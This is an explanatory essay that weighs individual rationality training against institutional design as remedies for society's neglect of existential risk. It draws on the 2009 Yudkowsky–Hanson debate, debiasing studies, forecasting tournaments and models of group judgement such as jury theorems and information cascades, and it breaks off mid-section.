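# Individual rationality or better institutions: what would fix society's failures in handling existential risk

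## The question and the 2009 dispute over it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. One example is an engineered virus that could kill everyone. A virus that killed a hundred million people would be terrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could recover. Writers who worry about existential risks mostly agree that societies neglect them, but disagree about why.

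Some blame society's failures in handling existential risk on poor reasoning. In their view, people misjudge small probabilities, believe what their friends believe and stop thinking once an answer feels comfortable, so the remedy is to teach them to reason better. Others blame the rules and incentives under which people pool what they know and act on it. They doubt that better reasoners, or even a well-designed AI, could make up for bad rules.

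The first camp cares about individual rationality, meaning one person's skill at forming accurate beliefs and choosing acts that serve their goals. A patient who tests positive for a rare disease shows this skill when she asks how many healthy people also test positive. The second camp cares about institutions, meaning lasting sets of rules, roles and incentives that govern how people share information, decide and act together. In a court of law, for example, each lawyer commits early to a position, presents only what supports it and hides the weak points of the case as far as the rules allow. Yet two such one-sided lawyers, facing each other under rules that force them to disclose documents, bring out much of the relevant evidence.

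The two views met in March 2009 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning that had only just opened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its founder, wrote the first essay. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote the reply. (The pair had a separate argument about the future of AI, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's employer, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).)

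### Religion as a symptom

Yudkowsky's essay *Raising the Sanity Waterline* (2009) treats religion as a sign of wider failures of reasoning. He argued that these failures would remain even if all religion vanished tomorrow. The "sanity waterline" is his term for the general level of reasoning in a population. Raising it far enough would eliminate common errors that survive when it is low.

He then asked what a teacher could teach that would cause students to lose their religion. The teacher may use only methods that are true and useful in general, may not mention religion or hint at it, and must draw every example from other subjects. Five years later, someone surveys the students and compares them with a control group. The syllabus he had in mind covers what counts as evidence and why, and Occam's razor (among explanations that fit the facts equally well, prefer the simplest). It teaches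 students to tell a real answer from a label that only ends curiosity, using cases from the history of science such as phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released. It also teaches the harder skill of giving up a belief when the evidence turns against it. Yudkowsky thought a quick introduction to nearly all of this would fit into one undergraduate course with no prerequisites.

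Yet some Nobel laureates, he went on, have not taken that course. He named the chemist Richard Smalley and the game theorist Robert Aumann, both religious. He argued that they could not be isolated exceptions, because if their colleagues had all known the basics, they would have corrected the two men or pitied them too much to give them a prize. Nobody, he reasoned, could win a Nobel while arguing that Santa Claus exists. He concluded that the waterline must be low even at the top of science.

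Yudkowsky based this diagnosis on a thought experiment and reported no such course or survey. Readers who do not consider religion an error will not accept it as a symptom. The argument about the laureates also has a gap, because a scientist may have learned the rules of evidence without applying them to religion. Aumann is a difficult case for the argument, since his best-known theorem concerns how rational people should revise their beliefs in light of one another's opinions. If he knew the rules but did not apply them to religion, another course might have done little for him.

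The example also supports the case for better institutions, perhaps more than Yudkowsky wished. Smalley and Aumann did first-rate work despite the failings he saw in them. Journals, rivals and repeated experiments tested their chemistry and game theory, but nothing comparable tested their faith. Even the imagined cure for the laureates is partly social, because it depends on colleagues who would notice and object.

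### Safety without martial arts

Writers on LessWrong liked to describe rationality as a martial art that each student has to train into himself. Hanson replied in *Rational Me or We?* that martial arts are good training for someone who expects to stand unarmed in a dark alley, but most people do far better by living in peaceful societies and paying others to fight. He made the same point about survivalists, who practise staying warm and fed under the worst conditions, while everybody else manages it by holding a job and going to the shops.

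Hanson thought that talk of rationality as self-defence makes a similar worst-case assumption about knowledge, picturing one person alone with a fixed stock of information and nobody to trust. He was more interested in collective truth-finding, in which a group turns its members' separate evidence into shared beliefs. He judged it easier to design institutions that do this well than tests of how well a lone person tells truth from falsehood.

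Hanson's example was the subsidised prediction market. A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. Say a contract pays one dollar if a certain dam fails this year, and it sells for 30 cents. An engineer with good reason to put the chance at 50% expects to gain 20 cents on each contract she buys, and her buying pushes the price towards her estimate. People who know nothing about dams can stay out and read the price. The subsidy gives informed traders something to win on questions that would otherwise attract few bets. Nobody has to master every subject or train against every bias, because someone who specialises in a single bias can look for places where it distorts the consensus and correct it there. Hanson has continued to pursue the idea. The podcast episode Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets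 (with Robin Hanson)* (2023) is about futarchy, his proposal to let such markets guide government policy.

The emphasis on lone reasoners had puzzled Hanson for years. The usual argument for being rational is that outsiders can exploit a person who is not. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit she started with and less money. In *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, Hanson (2001) pointed out that the same argument applies to any group that does not behave like a single rational mind, such as a committee whose majority votes run in the same kind of circle. Yet few people worry about irrational groups. He offered the guess that humans evolved to treat apparent rationality as a sign of mental ability, and so care about it where it makes a person look clever.

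### Decisions that nobody else can make

Although Patri Friedman, a poker player, worked on better institutions, he was dumbfounded by Hanson's position. In *Individual Rationality Is a Matter of Life and Death* (2009), he described two occasions when he could have died in a vehicle because he was not thinking clearly. In one he should not have driven, and in the other he should have told the driver to be more careful. A market would not have helped in either case, because markets take money and attention to run, and nobody will open one on whether a particular young man should get into a particular car.

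He drew his general point from poker. Players love reading their opponents, but an opponent's telling twitch matters in few hands, while a player's own weaknesses are present in every hand. He thought life outside the casino was similar. In the comments, he proposed going through a day, noting every decision, perhaps hundreds, and asking whether some institution could take each one over entirely. He predicted that almost none would qualify. Another commenter on Hanson's essay compared rationality to first aid, noting that paramedics know more than a bystander who can do chest compressions, but the bystander is there when the heart stops.

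Cars were an odd example, and several readers objected to it. One imagined a country where everyone drives as well as the racing champion Michael Schumacher but drivers cannot agree on which side of the road to use. Others pointed to insurance premiums, speed limits and manufacturers' spending on safety. One commenter supplied figures for the United States in 2007, when there were 37,248 fatal crashes over 3.03 trillion vehicle-miles, or one for every 81 million miles. At 12,000 miles a year, that is one fatal crash in nearly seven thousand years of driving. This average shows how safe the roads have become for drivers with quite ordinary judgement, but it includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it does not show that Friedman's two lapses were harmless.

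Friedman conceded that the few decisions an institution could take over would be among the most important, such as medical treatment and how to invest one's money. His argument rests on the number of decisions, while Hanson's is better read as resting on how much is at stake in them. Decisions that bear on human extinction are few, and the people who make them mostly work in governments, companies and laboratories, so by Friedman's own reasoning they look more like the few that an institution could take over.

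### Smarter bricks

Even so, somebody has to build the institutions. One commenter under Hanson's essay was very interested in group mechanisms but suspected that one could build better systems out of "smarter bricks". Suppose the ideal institution needs a million committed supporters. In a world of six billion, as it was then, the million most rational people are those above about the 99.98th percentile, and the commenter thought that even people at that level were not rational enough to support it. If so, the options are to start with institutions that can grow from small groups or to train more people.

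A defender of Hanson's view answered that people who merely want the truth can back a prediction market and accept its prices without knowing how to bet well. A good objection was that doctors would all sincerely say they want to know what helps their patients, but if an institution showed that some of their treatments were useless, they would find reasons why the institution was flawed. The objector proposed making the doctors more rational first, and somebody asked whether this would itself require institutional change.

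Science is the best counterexample anyone produced. Another commenter observed that scientists have often been petty, vain and stubborn about their own theories, yet accepted experiment as the way to settle disputes. Part of the explanation is that people agree to a procedure more readily than to a conclusion, because each expects the procedure to prove them right. By the time experiments start to go against a theory, rejecting the procedure would make its author a laughing stock. That seems right about science, where the procedure took hold long ago, but it is less reassuring about a new institution that nobody defers to yet.

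A commenter on *Individual Rationality Is a Matter of Life and Death* made the stronger claim that only fit institutions evolve, not good ones, so in a peaceful and fairly unified world somebody has to design the good ones. The commenter therefore saw no sense in talking about much better institutions without a much more rational elite. Political scientists might resist the choice between design and evolution. *How Institutions Evolve* (Lewis and Steinmo, 2012) describes gradual institutional change as an evolutionary process in which human thought keeps producing new variants and selection works on them. On this account, designers supply the variation. But selection favours whatever survives and spreads, which is not necessarily what finds the truth, and it works by letting some variants fail. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from the failure. Some of the improvement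 therefore has to come from foresight, and that foresight has to come from the people and institutions already in place, a difficulty known as the bootstrapping problem.

Yudkowsky also considered how reasoners fare as groups. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, written that same March, he addressed the prospect that scientists, atheists and similar people would always lose to groups united by fervour. *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* describes a country of rationalists facing invaders who know no probability theory but follow orders. He wrote that an uncoordinated mob gets slaughtered, however good its members' ideas are, but he attributed to other people the prediction that the rationalists would "obviously" lose.

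### A dispute about the next hour of effort

As one reader explained better than either essay had, the two sides disagreed about marginal benefits, that is, about what the next hour or dollar would buy, and neither thought the other's remedy worthless. On a quick reading, the exchange can look like a quarrel over whether individual rationality matters at all. Friedman took Hanson to be calling it as useless as karate, but the writer of a reply that appears to be Hanson's denied having meant "useless" and said that "balance was more the idea".

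The two sides did disagree on this point. One commenter conceded that complete irrationality leads to death or ruin, but thought an intelligent graduate would gain much less from also learning the techniques of a rationality blog. Friedman answered that the clever, highly educated people he knew still made plenty of avoidable mistakes. Neither offered any measurements, and the reader who had spoken of marginal benefits said that without decent data it was hard to know how much to emphasise each strategy. That was a fair assessment, since the exchange relied almost entirely on anecdote and analogy.

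It also mixed the question of how an individual should live with the question of how to lower existential risk. Friedman's examples concern benefits to the person who does the reasoning: surviving a car journey, or signing up for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of later revival. When a commenter objected that governments and large institutions make decisions with far larger effects, the reply was that a single person has almost no influence on those decisions, so effort spent on one's own skills achieves much more. This is hard to fault as advice on how to live, but it offers very little guidance on lowering existential risk, which depends on whether the effort changes a handful of decisions that affect everyone. Better reasoning could even increase that risk if the person who acquires it designs weapons. For a related reason, one participant doubted that a world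 full of excellent rationalists would necessarily be friendly.

Existential risk barely came up. Hanson jokingly conceded that training for solitary combat might suit lone Einsteins who had to stop a robot rampage. LessWrong had temporarily banned discussion of AI, and one reader complained that the ban prevented them from explaining why Hanson's point was good.

### From one judgement to an outcome

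Whether better reasoning would reduce this kind of danger depends on what happens to a judgement after someone makes it. For example, a laboratory might be considering an experiment on a dangerous virus.

1. A person judges. A scientist estimates the chance that the virus will escape, and may get it wrong.
2. Judgements are pooled. A safety board hears from several scientists and arrives at one view, by a vote, an average or deference to the most senior person in the room. It can lose an accurate estimate along the way.
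3. Incentives turn belief into choice. The board may believe the correct figure and approve the experiment anyway, because the laboratory gets the grant and the credit while most of the harm from an escape would fall on strangers.
4. Many actors' choices produce an outcome. Other laboratories face the same decision. If a hundred of them each run an independent 1% chance of a catastrophic escape, the chance of at least one escape is 63%.

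## What training can do for one person's judgement

A scientist who estimates the chance that a virus will escape is judging a rare event with potentially vast consequences. Psychologists have spent decades documenting the errors people make in such estimates. A year before the LessWrong dispute, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, applied their findings to dangers that could kill everyone.

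### Errors about rare and vast dangers

People often fail to value an outcome in proportion to its size, which psychologists call scope neglect. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, three groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds drowned each year in uncovered oil ponds, and said how large a tax rise they would accept to pay for nets. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundred times as many birds raised the amount they would pay by a tenth. People were only slightly more sensitive to scale when human lives were at risk. When researchers raised the alleged risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, people offered about four times as much to remove it.

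People often say they would pay about as much to save a few birds from an oil spill as to save many. The most widely accepted explanation is that they picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and decide how much to pay based on that image. If so, a disaster that kills everyone may bring to mind much the same image as one that kills a tenth of humanity.

People also judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic). Many residents of flood plains refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices, and they seem to prepare only for floods as bad as the worst they remember. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so Yudkowsky suggested that people tend to underestimate the risk of one. That is plausible, but the same habit can also make people overestimate a risk. People overestimate rare causes of death, especially the kind that newspapers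 report, and in one study they wrongly thought murder killed more people than diabetes. Films about the end of the world could have a similar effect, because they give viewers fictional examples to recall.

Detail also misleads people into the conjunction fallacy, which is rating a detailed story as more likely than one part of it. Professional analysts at a forecasting congress estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group of analysts estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be suspended, and gave significantly higher answers. But the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because relations are suspended whenever both happen.

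People make a related mistake about chains of events. If a plan for preventing a disaster needs seven independent safeguards, each 90% reliable, the chance that all seven hold is only 48%, and people tend to guess higher. If the disaster could happen in seven independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 52%, and people tend to guess lower. Detailed reassurance therefore sounds more convincing than it should. But a detailed story about how humanity ends also sounds more likely than it should, so correcting this error would make some people more worried and others less.

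Scope neglect is a separate problem for a teacher. People in the bird experiment were told the number of birds, and they may have believed it and still not cared a hundred times as much about a hundred times as many birds. A course in probability would not obviously change that.

### From one session to one semester

Warning people about an error does little. Yudkowsky also describes an experiment, based on a real lawsuit, in which people judged whether a city had been negligent in not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge. About 24% of those who knew only what the city had known thought it should have taken precautions. When people also learned that a flood followed, 57% called the city negligent. In a third group, who were told about the flood and instructed to avoid hindsight bias, 56% still did.

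Practice with feedback works better, though far from perfectly. Yudkowsky reports an experiment in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it did so 34% of the time. Researchers then scored the answers and explained the problem at length. When people answered new questions, the figure dropped to 19%.

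Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested how much a single training session could reduce bias. They randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to watch a half-hour video or play an hour-long detective game. Players looked for a missing neighbour, made judgements on thin evidence and learned after each level how biased those judgements were. The lessons covered confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already suspects), the habit of explaining behaviour by character rather than circumstances, and the belief that one is less biased than other people.

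Players' bias scores fell by 46% immediately after the game and were still 35% below their starting level eight weeks later. For the video, the drops were 19% and 20%. The game's effect was 1.68 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread) at first and 1.11 after eight weeks, which is very large for an hour's work. In a companion experiment with a different game and different biases, scores fell by 32% at first and were still 24% down after twelve weeks.

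These figures compare people with their own earlier scores, and everyone in the experiments received some training, so part of the gain could come from practice at taking the tests. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes another trial in which people who watched an unrelated video were also less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who had played the games.

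It matters more whether people use the skill elsewhere. Morewedge and colleagues found that players improved by 0.65 standard deviations after eight weeks on forms of confirmation bias that the game had not taught, but this was still measured with questions on a bias test. Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that measured behaviour at least two weeks after training, or in a realistic setting unlike the training. They found only twelve, eleven of which used games or videos, often on the same few biases. Just one met their standard for showing that the skill transferred. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training would substantially help people make better decisions in real life.

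In that one study, *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field* (2019), Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge trained 290 graduate students enrolled in professional courses. The students also had to solve a business case, without knowing it was connected to the training. Because of their timetables, some did the case before the training and others afterwards. The case is about a motor-racing team with a history of engine failures and is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The story and its payoffs make racing look attractive, as the Association for Psychological Science explains in *Debiasing Your Decisions*, but anyone who analyses the data properly should see that the engine is almost certain to fail.

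Trained students were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option, according to the abstract that Bownds (2019) quotes in *Training to reduce cognitive biases*. Korteling and colleagues give 19% for the same result. The students' write-ups suggest that they had become less one-sided in testing the case for racing. Korteling and colleagues wondered whether the students had merely learned the trick of looking for disconfirming evidence whenever they are given a hypothesis.

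PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* presents the result as reassurance that training does not make people overcorrect, but warns that it comes from a single field experiment. The reassurance seems premature because withdrawing was the right answer, so training that simply made students more cautious would also have raised their scores. The field experiment was also a case exercise, in which nobody stood to lose a contract by withdrawing.

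The closest thing so far to the undergraduate course Yudkowsky imagined is a critical thinking class at an American state university. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 students who took it with 284 who took other introductory philosophy courses. The teacher introduces each rule with a case so easy that almost everybody gets it right. In one case, a woman who may choose one of three envelopes opens one, finds $5 and keeps it without looking in the others. The students work out her mistake themselves and commit to the rule that one should compare an option with its alternatives. For the rest of the semester they meet cases in which the same rule is harder to spot, and when they miss it, the teacher reminds them of the envelopes.

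One test asked how strong a reason money or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered gives for carrying on. On a scale from 1 (no reason) to 7, the class average fell from 5.4 to 1.4 over the semester, while the other students stayed at about 5.5. Sixteen months later, on new questions, the class averaged 1.9 and the other students 4.2. The class improved on four of the five rules the course taught. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, where students had done well from the start. The class mostly still accepted sound arguments, so they had not simply learned to doubt everything.

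Still, students chose their own courses, though self-selection alone can hardly explain the result, since both groups began with similar scores. Only 94 of the 397 students answered the final survey, 28 of them from the critical thinking class. Each test had one question per rule in a format the students already knew, and one of the researchers had taught the class. The test scores also don't show how often these students abandon failing projects in their own lives.

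Across the field, the effects are much smaller. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (2025), Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues found 54 randomised trials with almost 11,000 participants. Where they could combine results on how much people committed biases, trained students improved on a control group by an average of 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student then does better than about 60% of untrained ones. The researchers rated every trial's methods as having an unclear or high risk of bias. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, two of them added that games worked better than lectures and that immediate feedback seemed to be the key. They also reported that education hardly reduced confirmation bias, which doesn't fit well with the results from the detective game.

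Those trials mostly concern students, but Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested the people who tell a government which disasters to prepare for. At the closing conference of one European country's national risk assessment, they got usable answers from 56 analysts, over half of those in the country. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than master's students, even on questions unrelated to risk. About 40 minutes of training reduced the bias in both groups. However, the analysts' average bias scores stayed above 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 on every test, and the experiment had no untrained group or later follow-up.

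Training can improve how people reason on tests, sometimes by a lot and for more than a year. It is less clear whether it corrects the errors most relevant to extinction. The games that Morewedge and colleagues used taught the conjunction rule. But the twelve studies that Korteling and colleagues reviewed covered fourteen biases, which did not include scope neglect or availability.

### The Center for Applied Rationality

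The community around LessWrong built its own training programme. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, ran workshops lasting several days, teaching techniques for thinking and for getting things done. In CFAR's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, 196 people completed a survey shortly before a workshop, and 135 of them (69%) completed another about a year later.

Such a design can show that people changed, but not that the workshop caused the change. Someone who signs up during a bad year will often be doing better a year later anyway, and people who enjoyed a workshop may be more willing to answer its organisers' questions. CFAR acknowledged that it was measuring everything that might follow from attending, including making a new friend or coming to see oneself differently. That is sensible for deciding whether to attend, but it is much less useful for judging whether the techniques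 work.

The outcomes are also a problem, because someone can become calmer and more effective without forming more accurate beliefs about pandemics. The largest effect was on a question CFAR devised itself, about whether people's emotions mostly help or hinder them in pursuing their goals. Neuroticism fell by 0.17 standard deviations. These changes may still matter a good deal to the people concerned.

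Critics on LessWrong asked for a comparison group. CFAR had considered surveying LessWrong readers, or people who had shown an interest in its workshops without attending, and decided against both. An earlier round of research did have a control group, but one of its members complained that the results had never appeared. A CFAR staff member agreed that the organisation should have posted them, and the omission was awkward because CFAR taught people to test their beliefs.

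CFAR's aims also shifted in 2016, when Anna Salamon, one of its founders, announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that it would try to improve both the individual and the group thinking of the fairly small number of people working on existential risk. This moved it somewhat closer to Hanson's concerns. Its 2017 impact report accordingly looked at what former participants had contributed to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Such a report can collect encouraging cases, but it cannot establish how many of those people would have done the same work without a workshop. One later assessment on LessWrong was that CFAR had generally been good for those who attended but had done rather poorly on its main goals.

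### Skill that people leave unused

A person may also have the skill but no reason to use it. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that people enjoy holding some beliefs, and indulge in them more when being wrong does them less harm. He calls this "rational irrationality". An engineer who is wrong about how much weight a bridge will bear may lose her career. But if a bad policy would cost her $1,000 and her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the election, her mistaken belief about the policy costs her, on average, a hundredth of a cent. If the belief is comforting or popular with her friends, she gains more from it than she loses.

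His own evidence came mainly from a survey that compared economists with the general public. Large differences of opinion remained after he adjusted for things like income and job security. Readers who distrust economists will not accept their answers as the standard of truth, and the survey did not vary how much a false belief would hurt the person holding it. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of such stakes in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). They offered Americans small payments for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank sharply. The money may have made people think harder, or they may have known the answers all along and been cheering for their side. Either way, people gave less accurate answers without the payments than they could have.

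The personal incentive to judge existential risk accurately looks extremely weak. Someone who dismisses the risk will very probably suffer the same fate as a neighbour who worries about it, since neither can do much about it alone. More training would not change that incentive.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues suggested in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) that skill might even make matters worse. They gave about 1,100 Americans a small table of results. For some, it described a trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, against 84% of the others, so the cream seems to have done harm, which is easy to miss if you look only at the 223 who got better. In other versions, the researchers swapped the labels so that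 the cream worked.

People who were good with numbers did better on the problem about whether a skin cream worked. Kahan and colleagues then presented the same figures as data on whether banning concealed handguns affected crime. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it fitted their politics than when it conflicted with them. Among less numerate people, the difference was 25 points. The researchers suggested that highly numerate people do the arithmetic only when they dislike the answer that first seems right.

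Later studies cast doubt on the suggestion that skill makes partisans worse. Persson and colleagues, in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), did not reproduce the extra polarisation among the most numerate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand state their finding in their title, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023). But no association also means that the numerate were no less prone to such reasoning, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with mathematics lessons. Yudkowsky similarly warns in his chapter that a person who learns about biases can become a "sophisticated arguer" who finds one in every unwelcome argument.

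### Good forecasters without feedback

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, skilled and motivated people forecast the risk of human extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). They recruited 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular dangers such as pandemics or AI, and 89 superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, chiefly those of the Good Judgment Project. Over four months, the participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and then argued with people from the other group. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as for good forecasts.

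The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, while the median domain expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were about 0.4% and 3%. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

In a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues had people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical discuss it for eight weeks. The participants read each other's arguments carefully, but their views changed little. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

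The superforecasters' record is limited evidence for trusting them on extinction, because they earned it on questions that typically resolved within months, where they could learn from their mistakes. The experts know more about the dangers, but some may have chosen their field because they already thought the danger was serious. Neither group has ever been scored on forecasts of extinction, and nobody could score those forecasts if extinction happened.

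Some of the tournament's short-run questions have since resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, reported the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. An AI system did so in July 2025. The institute found no clear relation between a person's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimate of the long-run risk of extinction.

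The missed AI forecasts are a reason to give the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk from AI less weight than their reputation suggests. They are not much of a reason to adopt 3% instead, since AI can win mathematics medals sooner than expected without becoming more likely to cause human extinction. The successful training described above depended on telling people quickly and repeatedly where they had gone wrong, which is impossible for forecasts of extinction. A safety board that consulted both groups would still have to decide how to act on estimates of 1% and 6%.

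## How accurate individuals can form an inaccurate group

A safety board with estimates of 1% and 6% could most simply average them. Averaging is a form of aggregation, as are votes and market prices, because it combines many judgements into one. A poor aggregation rule can produce an inaccurate group judgement from accurate individual ones. In philosophy, the "independence thesis" is the claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. If the first half is true of real institutions, a training course could make every board member more accurate and leave the board almost as wrong as before. If the second half is, good rules could make up for a lot of poor reasoning.

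### Majorities and shared mistakes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the classic result in favour of pooling judgements. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* explains, concerns a group that takes a majority vote on a question with a right answer. If each voter is more than 50% likely to be right, and the voters judge independently, then larger groups are more likely to get the answer right, and their accuracy approaches 100% as they grow. For an odd number n of voters, each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

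P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With 101 voters, each still right 60% of the time, that probability rises to about 0.98.

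Under the same formula, a group whose members are usually wrong is right even less often than they are individually. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a 101-person group is right about 2% of the time.

Independence matters just as much. Suppose that in 30% of cases every voter relies on the same misleading source, such as a faulty study of how a virus spreads. They are all wrong in those cases, so the majority cannot be right more than 70% of the time, however many people vote. Each voter can still be as accurate as before, since being right six times out of seven in the remaining cases makes them right 60% of the time overall. A majority of three such voters is right 66% of the time, and adding another 98 voters raises that by less than four percentage points.

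Training that sharpens people's judgement only in the other 70% of cases would not raise that ceiling, but teaching them to check the source would. Biases such as scope neglect pose a similar problem, because many people err in the same direction and averaging does not cancel their errors. For example, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI's chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Their forecasts averaged about 5.5%, and a board relying on that average would still have been badly unprepared.

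Votes can also combine into a contradiction. Suppose the board will stop an experiment only if the virus could both spread between people and escape from the laboratory. One member believes both, another believes only that it could spread, and the third believes only that it could escape. Two of the three accept each danger, yet two vote to let the experiment go ahead. Philosophers call this the doctrinal paradox, and the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with three judges deciding a contract case. Teaching the members logic would not help, because each member's views are consistent. The board has to decide whether to vote on the reasons or on the conclusion.

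### Verdicts without reasons

Board members often hear what their colleagues have decided before they give their own view, and may not hear why. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, explains how this can lead to an information cascade, in which people sensibly follow those who went before them and their own evidence never reaches anyone else.

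Suppose board members speak in turn about whether a laboratory's containment plan is safe. Each has studied the plan alone and has a 70% chance of reading it correctly. Before anyone studied it, the plan was as likely to be safe as unsafe. Members say only "safe" or "unsafe", and each wants only to be right.

1. The first member announces her own reading.
2. If the second member's reading agrees with her verdict, he repeats it. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin.
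3. Suppose both have said "safe". The third member now says "safe" even if her own reading was "unsafe". The second verdict may have come from a coin toss, but it is still some evidence, and on everything she knows the plan has a 57% chance of being safe.
4. The fourth member realises that the third would have said "safe" whatever she had read, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him.

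If the first two members disagree, their readings cancel out and the third starts afresh, as if she were the first to speak.

If the plan is unsafe, the first member wrongly says "safe" 30% of the time. The second member then agrees with her if he also misreads the plan (30%) or if he reads it correctly but loses the coin toss (half of 70%, or 35%). The chance that both say "safe" is therefore 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.195. By the same reasoning, the chance that both say "unsafe" is 0.7 × 0.85, or 0.595. They disagree the remaining 21% of the time, and the process starts again. The share of cascades that are wrong is thus 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%.

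A member working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so even an enormous board is only about five percentage points more accurate than its first speaker, although no member has reasoned badly.

In this model, training that raised each member's accuracy from 70% to 80% would reduce wrong cascades to about 14%. The board could instead publish all its members' readings before anyone gives a verdict, without training them. A majority of eleven readings would then be wrong about 8% of the time, and a majority of 101 less than once in 50,000 times. Eleven ordinary members who publish their readings would therefore do better than any number of well-trained members who announce only their verdicts.

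The comparison somewhat favours rules because the model assumes that people already reason perfectly, so training can improve only their private readings. It also assumes that the readings are independent and that members report them. Members may not report what they know, as psychologists find in hidden-profile experiments, where each member holds different facts.

Cascades can also break. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a survey of research on how beliefs spread, notes that a group will eventually reach the right answer if some members may receive evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier verdicts. An inspector who has found a hole in the filter will not defer to nine colleagues who have only read the plan. But if a catastrophe has never happened before, evidence that strong may not arrive until it does.

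### Good methods that fail in company

Board members already have their evidence, but scientists also have to decide which experiments to run, and those decisions determine what anyone can learn. *The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) proves that, in this kind of search, rational individuals can form an irrational group, and a rational group can have irrational members.

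In one version of their model, doctors choose among several treatments for a disease in each round. Each treatment has a fixed average benefit that the doctors do not know, and no finite run of results can make them certain which is best. Each doctor sees her own results and those of her neighbours in a network that connects everyone, directly or through others. Her method is a rule for setting the probability that she uses each treatment next, given all the results she has seen. The method succeeds if her chance of choosing a best treatment approaches 100% as the rounds go on. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues judge choices rather than beliefs because a doctor who rotated through every treatment forever would learn which was best but keep prescribing the others.

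They then define four standards of rationality, two for one person's method and two for a set of methods that a group's members use.

| Standard | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Convergent in isolation | The method succeeds for a doctor working alone. |
| Convergent in an isolated group | Every doctor succeeds when all of them use methods from the set and each method has at least one user. |
| Universally convergent | The method succeeds whatever the doctor's colleagues do. |
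| Group universally convergent | Every doctor using the set succeeds, even among outsiders who never learn, provided each method has a user and a chain of fellow users links them all. |

A method can meet the standard for a doctor working alone and still fail in a group. Suppose a doctor repeatedly chooses between two treatments, usually picking the one with the better record so far. In round n, she tries the other with probability 1/nᵏ, where k is the number of people whose results she sees, including herself. She therefore experiments less when she has more evidence to go on, which is not unreasonable, though the formula looks odd.

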